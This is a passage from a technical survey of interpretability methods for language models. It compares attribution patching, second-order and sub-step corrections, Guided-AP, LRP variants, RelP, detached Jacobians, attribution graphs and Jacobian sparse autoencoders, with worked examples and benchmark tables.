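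Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into K equal sub-steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each. With aₖ = a + (k/K)δ, the estimate is

Δ̂_K = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], for k = 0, …, K − 1.

Each sub-step is 1/K as long as the patch, so the bound on its remainder is 1/K³ as large. Adding K of these gives

|Δ − Δ̂_K| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

For the sigmoid, the estimates are:

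| Sub-steps | Estimate | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.40 | 2.52 |
| 2 | −0.840 | 0.038 |
| 4 | −0.921 | 0.043 |
| 8 | −0.890 | 0.012 |

The result for two sub-steps is accurate only by luck, because the errors of −0.30 in the first sub-step and +0.34 in the second nearly cancel. From four to eight sub-steps, the error falls by a factor of 3.5, close to the factor of 4 expected from 1/K² scaling.

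The midpoint rule reaches the same accuracy with fewer calculations. Taking the gradient at the middle of each of four steps gives −0.890, the same as eight second-order sub-steps, and requires no second derivatives. When both methods use the same number of short steps, the midpoint rule's leading error is a quarter as large.

### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads, using 35 to 280 prompts for each combination of model and task. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the error for the five most important heads, in percent:

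| Task and model | Attribution patching | One HVP | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
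| Factual, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Factual, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On IOI, five sub-steps reduce the error for Llama-3.1-8B by 82%. For Pythia-410M, a single HVP correction overshoots, as it does for the sigmoid, and more than doubles the error. A third-order Taylor expansion also fails for this model, but three or more sub-steps prevent the overshoot. On the factual task, the improvement is small for every model.

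Over all heads and prompts, a single HVP reduced the median error from 4.1–7.4% to 0.5–1.3%, depending on the model. For the inputs to MLP neurons, it reduced errors of about 35% to 12–16%. For the neurons' outputs, it barely helped (from 4.3% to 4.0% in Pythia-410M). Zhang and Wang say this is because the response to these outputs is nearly linear. But heads start with similarly small errors, and the correction removes most of them. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because a single neuron has a tiny effect.

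Better estimates changed the rankings less than one would expect from these error figures. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching badly underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4. The correction raised this estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and moved the head from 27th to 12th place, closer to its true rank of 7th. Over all heads, however, the rank correlation with the exact effects hardly changed (0.568 before and 0.567 after). On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the estimates identified 70.1% of the top five heads without correction, 72.5% with one HVP, and 83.2% with five sub-steps.

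Zhang and Wang also used the correction to choose the edges of circuits. On six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the average scores were:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.08 | 0.052 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.049 |
| One HVP | 1.59 | 0.045 |
| Five sub-steps | 1.90 | 0.032 |

Five sub-steps gave better results than both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of the six combinations. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG had a much higher CPR (3.29 compared with 2.15). These results come from HVPs computed separately for each edge, so patching the edges exactly would probably have taken less compute.

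### The remaining error of integrated gradients

On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients (IG) has an error of 40.57%, although it should converge to the exact effect. Zhang and Wang define the method correctly, with a separate path for each head, and describe the result as an accuracy ceiling.

An extrapolation supports the earlier conclusion that IG and the multi-step correction converge to the same wrong value. If the error after K sub-steps is a fixed amount plus a term proportional to 1/K², then errors of 43.16% for one sub-step and 40.66% for five give a fixed amount of 40.56%, almost exactly IG's error. For the factual task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same calculation gives 31.90%, and IG's error is 31.95%.

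The metric can't explain the gap, because the fundamental theorem of calculus holds for any smooth metric. The most likely explanation is that the estimates and the exact measurements refer to different patches. The paper's introduction describes copying clean activations into the corrupted run, while its appendix on IG describes moving the activation from clean to corrupted within the clean run. Using one direction for the measurements and the other for the estimates would produce an error that more integration points can't remove.

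If this explanation is right, the small improvements on the factual task are weak evidence of how well second-order corrections work. In Gemma-2-2B, the methods could remove only about 11 of the 52 percentage points of error, and five sub-steps removed nearly all of those. The correction did much better in a separate test on 49 factual prompts with natural substitutions, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. There, one HVP reduced the mean error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

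### Correcting only flagged components

To save compute, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components whose reliability score R̃ is at least some threshold τ. Each uncorrected estimate then omits a quadratic term smaller than τ|Δ̂|. The error in the sum of the separate effects is therefore at most

τ Σ|Δ̂ᵢ| + Σ L₃,ᵢ‖δᵢ‖³/6,

where the first sum covers the uncorrected components and the second covers all of them. In GPT-2 on IOI, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement at a reported 28% of the cost.

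However, computing R̃ requires δᵀHδ, which is all the correction needs. For head 11 of layer 4, Zhang and Wang calculate R̃ from the corrected estimate, as |0.404 − 0.174|/0.174 = 1.32. Adding the correction after computing R̃ therefore takes almost no extra compute.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, measures interactions between pairs of inputs. It applies IG twice. The first application gives the attribution of input i, and the second divides this attribution among all the inputs. For two different inputs i and j, the result is

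Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²M/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at x̄ + αβ(x − x̄). When i = j, there is also a first-order term, (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ dα dβ. Since IG satisfies completeness at both stages, all the Γᵢⱼ add up to M(x) − M(x̄). For xy at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, the four values are 1.5 each, and they add up to 6.

Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a transformer that classified "this movie was not bad" as positive. In a simpler network that classified the sentence as negative, most interactions were negative. In ReLU networks, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the method first replaces ReLU with the smooth function log(1 + exp(βz))/β. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 samples to approximate the integrals, and often about 50.

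Zhang and Wang used the second-order part of this method to correct attribution patching. If the Hessian is constant, the double integral of αβ gives δᵀHδ a weight of ¼ instead of the ½ in Taylor's theorem. For the function a², patching a from 3 to 0 gives a linear estimate of −18 and a δᵀHδ of 18. Adding half of δᵀHδ to the estimate gives the exact change of −9, but adding a quarter gives −13.5. The full method avoids this error because its first-order term, which averages the gradient along the path, supplies the other ¼.

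The partial method was 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points worse than five sub-steps on all nine benchmark tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. But it avoided the overshoot in Pythia-410M, where its error was 22.22%.

### Guided-AP on a single prompt

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) proposes Guided-AP, which patches a few components exactly instead of using second derivatives. These exact measurements remove the errors in those components' estimates and also show how far off the other estimates are likely to be.

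Suppose five estimates are 4.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the true effects are 3.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and there is time for two exact patches. Checking the two largest estimates leaves a total error of 0.7. Guided-AP might instead check the first and third. The third shows that a typical estimate is 0.2 too high. Subtracting 0.2 from the three unchecked estimates leaves a total error of 0.1.

The components used to calculate the shift have to be typical, so the method sorts all components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and draws the same number from each. It then shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error of this sample. The median minimizes the total absolute error in the sample, and a few very large errors barely affect it. The method uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

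Calculating the shift from the errors of the largest estimates works badly. In the example, those errors are −1.0 and −0.2, and a shift based on their median, −0.6, would raise the total error to 1.1. In the paper's tests, this kind of shift increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

The tests covered every MLP neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Guided-AP measured 256 neurons per layer, 64 of them to calculate the shift. The baseline spent the same time checking the largest estimates. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17–26% lower than the baseline's in Gemma, depending on the task, and 11–24% lower in the Qwen models. The reduction in Gemma fell to 10–23% when the same estimates were scored with a higher-precision output calculation. It was 16–25% when the measurements also used the higher precision, so rounding alone doesn't explain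 the shared error.

On a subset of the IOI prompts, the paper also compared Guided-AP with other corrections in Gemma. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One HVP for each of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
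| Four HVP sub-steps for each of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.52 |
| IG with four points for each of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 73.76 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Running four HVP sub-steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. The HVP and IG methods left the other neurons' estimates unchanged, which limits how much they could reduce the total error. Even without that limit, their running times would make them hard to recommend here.

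Attribution patching already had an error of only 1.47%, and on the full set of prompts both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction is therefore useful when the sizes of thousands of small effects matter, but unnecessary for ranking the top neurons. Its speed advantage also depends on the required accuracy. To get the error on IOI below 1%, checking the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact checks were enough and took about a third of Guided-AP's time. On the factual task, Guided-AP didn't reach the target.

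### Guided-AP across prompts

A component's error often recurs on other prompts for the same task. The second version of Guided-AP measures errors on a set of calibration prompts and adds each component's mean error to its average estimate on new prompts. It needs no exact patches on the new prompts.

The paper tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,600 exact measurements across 50 calibration prompts. On 100 new factual prompts, the error of the average effects fell by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so a small share of the heads must have caused most of the error.

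On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. The paper attributes this to the choice of measurements, which favoured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. Suppose a head's estimate is large and 2 too high on one prompt in ten, and exact on the others, so that its average is 0.2 too high. If the program measures the head only where the estimate is large, it subtracts 2 from the average and leaves it 1.8 too low. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the error. Measuring each head on a random selection of prompts would avoid this bias but use more measurements on unimportant heads.

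Calibration also takes time. Where the correction helped, the paper projects that it needs about 500 to 2,700 prompts to become a better use of that time than exact checks. Guided-AP can also use the recurring errors to choose which heads to check on each new prompt. This needs between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to become worthwhile, and in some tests it never did.

### Comparison of the methods

The table measures compute in forward passes, with a backward pass counted as two. Every row except the last gives the compute for one prompt pair.

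| Method | What it estimates | Compute | Main condition for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Exact effect of one patch | 1 per component | Backup components hide an effect |
| Attribution patching | Effect of one patch | About 4 in total | The slope changes along the patch |
| AtP* | Effect of one patch | Under 6 in total, plus the passes for GradDrop | The error arises in later layers |
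| GIM | Joint effect of many patches | About 4 in total | Only one component changes |
| EAP-IG | Each edge's share of a joint effect | About 17 in total for five blends | Blended embeddings are abnormal inputs |
| Midpoint gradient | Effect of one patch | About 3 per component | Most of the path is flat |
| IG along one component's path | Effect of one patch, divided among its parts | About 3 per point and component | A part's share differs from its own effect |
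| Separate HVPs | Effect of one patch | More than an exact patch per component | The curvature changes along the patch |
| HVPs with K sub-steps | Effect of one patch | At least K times as much as one HVP | The sub-steps are still too long |
| Integrated Hessians | Interactions between pairs of inputs | Often 50 to 300 second-derivative samples | ReLU is left unsmoothed |
| Guided-AP, one prompt | Effects of many separate patches | About 4 in total, plus 1 per measured component | The errors have mixed signs |
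| Guided-AP, many prompts | Average effects over a dataset | About 4 per prompt, plus calibration | The calibration measurements are unrepresentative |

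## Fixing attention weights and gates to obtain an exact linear map

The methods so far linearize a nonlinear operation by differentiating it. Another option is to write the operation as the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input, and then treat that factor as a constant. GELU(z) has this form because it equals Φ(z)·z. At z = 1 the factor is 0.841, and freezing it turns GELU into the line 0.841z, which gives the correct output at z = 1.

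The slope of this line is wrong, however. If z rises by 0.1, the true output rises by 0.109. The gradient predicts 0.108 and the frozen line predicts only 0.084. The true slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), and freezing drops the second term, which describes how the factor itself changes. For patches that start at z = 1, the predictions are:

| New value of z | True change | Gradient | Frozen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
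| 1.1 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 1.113 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.683 |

The frozen factor is f(z)/z, the average slope of f between zero and z, which ε-LRP also uses. It therefore gives the exact change in f when z is set to zero, but it is less accurate than the gradient for small changes in z. A linear map can thus reproduce an output without correctly predicting how that output would change.

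The same algebra covers whole layers. Suppose a layer computes y = S(x)x, where S(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. Replacing x with x′ while keeping S(x) leaves an error of

(S(x′) − S(x))x′.

The error is zero if x′ is zero or if the patch doesn't change S. This is why fixing the denominator of RMSNorm gave the exact result for a patch that replaced the stream with a vector of the same length.

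In an attention head, S contains the attention weights. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 to positions with values of 1 and 0, and so outputs 0.88. If a new query swaps the two weights, the output falls to 0.12. With the weights frozen, the head would still output 0.88, because the query affects the output only through the weights.

### LRP rules for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Freezing helps with this, because a linear map without a constant term divides its whole output among its inputs. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list rules that researchers have developed for transformers, including these:

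| Operation | Held constant | What the attribution leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | The denominator | Rescaling of the other contributions |
| GELU or SiLU | Φ(z) or σ(z) | Changes in the factor |
| Attention | The attention weights | Changes in where the head attends |

Many MLP layers also multiply two branches, one of which acts as a gate. The usual rule halves the gradient at this multiplication, as GIM does.

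Researchers disagree about attention. Ali and colleagues (2022) hold the attention weights constant, a method called CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues (2024) objected that this ignores everything that happens through the weights. Their AttnLRP gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the weights. It passes the second half back through the softmax, then splits it equally between queries and keys. If rⱼ is the relevance of weight αⱼ and sⱼ is the score at position j, the softmax rule is

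Rⱼ = sⱼ(rⱼ − αⱼ Σₖ rₖ).

For the head above, with scores of 2 and 0, CP-LRP assigns the whole 0.88 to the first value. AttnLRP assigns 0.44 to that value and 0.44 to the first weight. When it passes the weight's share back through the softmax, the first score receives only about 0.1 and the second receives nothing, so about three quarters of that share is lost. AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is gradient times input, so it also has the saturation problem. With scores of 8 and 0, the first score would receive about 0.001.

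CP-LRP propagates no relevance through the softmax, so queries and keys receive none. A word whose only role is to direct a head's attention to another word gets no relevance for that role.

### Comparison with leave-one-out effects

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested which version comes closer to the effect of removing one word. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). They masked each word in turn, measured the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these leave-one-out effects with the attributions. They also removed words cumulatively, once from the most to the least relevant and once in the opposite order, and recorded the gap between the two results, which is larger when the ranking is better.

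| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, ignoring the attention weights more than doubles the correlation. On IMDB it makes almost no difference, perhaps because words in longer texts are more strongly related to each other. You et al. also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers, and found that most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers.

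They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. That is plausible, since a first-order expansion often fails for softmax. But CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Even CP-LRP's correlations are modest, and freezing attention weights makes some disagreement with masking unavoidable. In the earlier example of attention self-repair, CP-LRP gives 0.5 to each of the two equally weighted positions, but masking either one alone has no effect.

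The last row of the table shows why leave-one-out effects should not be the only standard. They are exact for removing a single word, but on IMDB they rank words for cumulative removal much worse than either version of LRP does.

You et al. also show that the attributions from AttnLRP's equal split depend on how a program groups its multiplications. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. Computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12, while computing x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. With either grouping, setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0.

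To test this in a network, they trained small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, which can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The attributions for two networks that computed the same function had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and almost none with the leave-one-out effects (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects, so consistency alone doesn't make an attribution accurate. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this particular regrouping.

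### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, uses LRP to estimate the effect of activation patching. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient ρ that LRP passes back to the component:

Δ̂ = (a′ − a)·ρ.

RelP freezes the normalization denominators and the factors Φ(z) or σ(z), and halves the gradient in gated MLP layers, which leaves the compute unchanged. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in their experiments, so the estimates still include the ordinary gradient through the softmax. Unlike CP-LRP, RelP therefore still estimates how a patch redirects attention, but this estimate fails when attention is saturated.

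They checked the estimates against activation patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. The contrasting prompts swapped the two names. Some of the correlations with the exact effects were:

| Model | Residual stream: AtP → RelP | Attention outputs: AtP → RelP | MLP outputs: AtP → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
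| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, and the difference was small in the one exception, attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvements were largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. They were mostly small for attention outputs, as expected from a method that leaves attention unchanged.

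The frozen map predicts these patches better than the gradient does, even though its local slope is wrong. The patches are large replacements, and the local slope isn't the right quantity for predicting their effects. The frozen factor for GELU always lies between 0 and 1, whereas GELU's slope ranges from −0.13 to 1.13, so the frozen map's errors may grow less over many layers. Nanda had also recommended fixing the normalization denominators for large patches.

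The correlations don't establish that RelP gets the sizes of the effects right, because doubling every estimate would leave them unchanged. A few very large errors can also greatly lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer is a likely source of such errors, because Nanda found poor estimates there, so part of the jump from 0.20 to 0.99 may come from correcting that one layer. The results are weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how well RelP would work on the much larger models now in use.

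Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They ran each circuit with the other features fixed at their average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP's circuits did about as well as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and took much less compute to find. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

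### The detached Jacobian

Freezing every nonlinearity turns the whole network into one linear map for a given prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The program runs the model normally but excludes the normalization denominators, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each gated MLP layer from differentiation. This operation is called detaching. Differentiating the output vector y with respect to each token's embedding xᵢ then gives a matrix Jᵢ⁺, and

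y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ.

For Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and columns. The sum matched the model's output to about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. This worked because the models' linear layers have no biases.

Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input doesn't reproduce the output. For RMSNorm, the product is zero. At (3, 4), the detached Jacobian is the identity matrix divided by 3.54, and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives the correct output of (0.85, 1.13). But if (3, 4) becomes 1% longer, the ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change in the output, while the detached one predicts a 1% rise.

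The title's "locally linear" is therefore misleading. Golden states that the map holds only at the exact input it was computed for, and that it may be very different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always whole tokens. This is a reasonable defence of the map as a description of one prompt. But replacing one token with another usually changes the input a lot, so the map still can't be used to predict the output for a different prompt.

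Reproducing a single output is also a weak test of an explanation, since many linear maps can do it. If the input is (3, 4) and the output is 10, the coefficients (2, 1), (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.6) all give 10. The choice of what to freeze determines which map a method produces. In a gated MLP layer that multiplies 2 by 3, Golden's method freezes one branch and credits all 6 to the other, while the LRP rule credits 3 to each branch. Both attributions sum to the output of 6.

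Golden analysed the matrices by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a series of input directions, each with an output direction and a strength. A few directions were much stronger than the rest. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of these corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", at least in the later layers. Golden takes the small number of strong directions as evidence that the model's computation is low-dimensional. However, the map yxᵀ/(x·x) also reproduces y from x, and it has only one direction for any network. The words are more informative, because the detached Jacobian uses the model's weights.

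In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the matrix for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Three models then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrix carries the concept, but the one-direction map would also push the activations toward "Golden Gate". The experiment doesn't test whether the matrix correctly predicts the effect of changing the original prompt.

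### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze attention and normalization but replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a model trained to predict the layer's output from its input using a small number of active features. SAEs would instead leave the MLP's nonlinearity between one set of features and the next. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

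For a given prompt, the program saves the attention weights and normalization denominators and treats them as constants. It also adds an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the result matches the original model's activations exactly. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. A contribution from feature s to feature t is

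A(s→t) = a_s·w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is the effect per unit of strength along all routes that don't pass through another feature.

Suppose feature s has strength 2 and writes the vector (1, 0) at an earlier token. A head attends to that token with weight 0.5, and its value and output matrices turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). If feature t reads the stream with the vector (0, 3), then w is 0.5·3 = 1.5 and the contribution of s to t is 2·1.5 = 3. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt leads to the output. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, below which the feature stays at zero.

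Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoted a letter of the completion "DAG". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces such graphs for open-weight models.

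The match with the original model is again exact by construction. Without the error terms and the frozen quantities, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The error terms can also hide most of the computation. When Claude refused a request for malware in scrambled text, the researchers couldn't trace why, because nearly everything at the scrambled words was error.

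More fundamentally, the graphs don't show why the model attended where it did. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" preceded the name. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

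Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. They switched off one feature and measured the effect on another. The ranking of these effects agreed fairly well with the ranking by influence in the graph (a Spearman correlation of 0.72). They also made the same changes in the original and frozen models and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the responses became much less accurate than their directions. They suspect that the frozen denominators are responsible, because the original model rescales the stream after a change.

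The case studies were an easier test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together, looked for effects in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also held the original model's attention weights at their original values. This makes the comparison with the graph fair, but neither result can include effects that pass through changes in attention. The interventions therefore support the graph's account of what information moved, but they don't test what would happen if the attention weights could change.

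### Attributing attention scores to features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of the attention scores. A score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, x_qᵀW_QK x_k, where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. If each stream is a sum of features, the product expands into a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

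For example, suppose the query position has two features, with strengths 2 and 1, and the key position has two features, with strengths 3 and 1. The first query feature interacts with the first key feature with a weight of 0.5, the second query feature interacts with the second key feature with a weight of −1, and the other pairs don't interact. The terms are 2·3·0.5 = 3 and 1·1·(−1) = −1, so the score is 2. This calculation requires no derivative and freezes only the normalization.

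To connect the scores to the graph, the program also has to calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. With transcoders, an edge can pass through a chain of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if there are five layers with 12 heads each, and a chain can pass through one head in each layer or bypass the layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible chains. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and edges through them again depend on gradients.

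In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name had high attention scores partly because features at the final "Aunt" interacted with "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features at "Sally" only where these heads computed their keys. Claude then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and they suspect that other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

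They also asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Unlike the earlier checks, this experiment lets attention change, so it directly tests the part of the computation that the frozen graphs leave out.

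The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at all positions, so explaining one score does not fully explain its weight. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 if the only other score is 0, but 0.12 if the other score is 4. The method can list the terms for every position, including those that lower a score, but a researcher has to work out by hand which other positions mattered.

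## Training sparse features so that the Jacobian between them is sparse

When Kamath and colleagues used SAE features at every layer, the edges through each MLP layer depended on derivatives between two sets of features. Even if only 32 features are active on each side of an MLP, every input feature may affect every output feature, for up to 1,024 connections at a single token. One remedy is to train the SAEs so that most of these derivatives are close to zero.

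### Dense connections between sparse features

Ordinary SAE training ignores what the model computes between one SAE and the next. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes how this creates unnecessary connections. A feature in one SAE may be missing from the next, split into several narrower features, or be absorbed into features that tend to occur with it. For example, if the first SAE has one feature for plural nouns and the second has five, for animals, tools, foods and so on, five connections carry one fact. These connections come from the SAEs and reveal little about the model.

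### The two autoencoders and their loss

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. Unlike a transcoder, this keeps the original MLP. Both use a top-k function, which leaves k features active at each token. If s_x and s_y are the vectors of feature strengths, the function from one to the other is

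f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k.

From right to left, τ_k keeps the k largest entries of s_x, the decoder d_x turns them into an activation, f is the MLP, and the encoder e_y turns its output into s_y. The Jacobian J has the entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂s_y,ᵢ/∂s_x,ⱼ. With MSE for the mean squared error and x̂ and ŷ for the reconstructions, the loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The last term penalizes the L1 norm of J, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This penalty favours a few large entries over many medium ones. For example, the vectors (5, 0) and (4, 3) both have Euclidean length 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs.

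### From a trillion entries to k × k

With 32,000 features in each SAE, J has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. However, τ_k sets every input and output feature outside the top k to zero, so any derivative involving one of those features is zero. J therefore has at most k × k nonzero entries per token, or 1,024 for k = 32.

Farnik and colleagues derived these entries by hand, because automatic differentiation would need k backward passes. Let F contain the decoder directions of the k active input features as columns, and let E contain the encoder weights of the k active output features as rows. The chain rule places them on either side of the MLP's own Jacobian, W_out D W_in:

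J_active = (E W_out) D (W_in F).

The formula covers MLPs like those in GPT-2 and Pythia. Gated MLPs, which most recent language models use, need a different one.

During training, the MLP runs on the real activation x instead of the reconstruction x̂. Otherwise, each update to the first SAE would change the second SAE's training data.

### A change of basis in two dimensions

Take an MLP with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and two outputs:

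W_in = [[1, 1], [1, 0], [0, 1]], W_out = [[1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]].

At x = (3, 1), all three neurons are active, so D is the identity matrix and

J = W_out W_in = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Both inputs affect both outputs. Now describe the input and output with the unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead. The MLP turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the Jacobian between the new features is

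[[3, 0], [0, 1]].

Each feature now affects only its counterpart, and the L1 norm has fallen from 6 to 4, although the MLP is the same.

At x = (−1, 3), the second neuron is off and the original Jacobian is [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. In the new basis it becomes [[2.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], which is dense again. Singular value decomposition can make any one matrix diagonal, so we learn little about the model from a sparse Jacobian for a single input. It is harder to find features that give sparse Jacobians for many inputs and also reconstruct the activations. SAEs have more features than the activation has dimensions, so they can use different features for different inputs.

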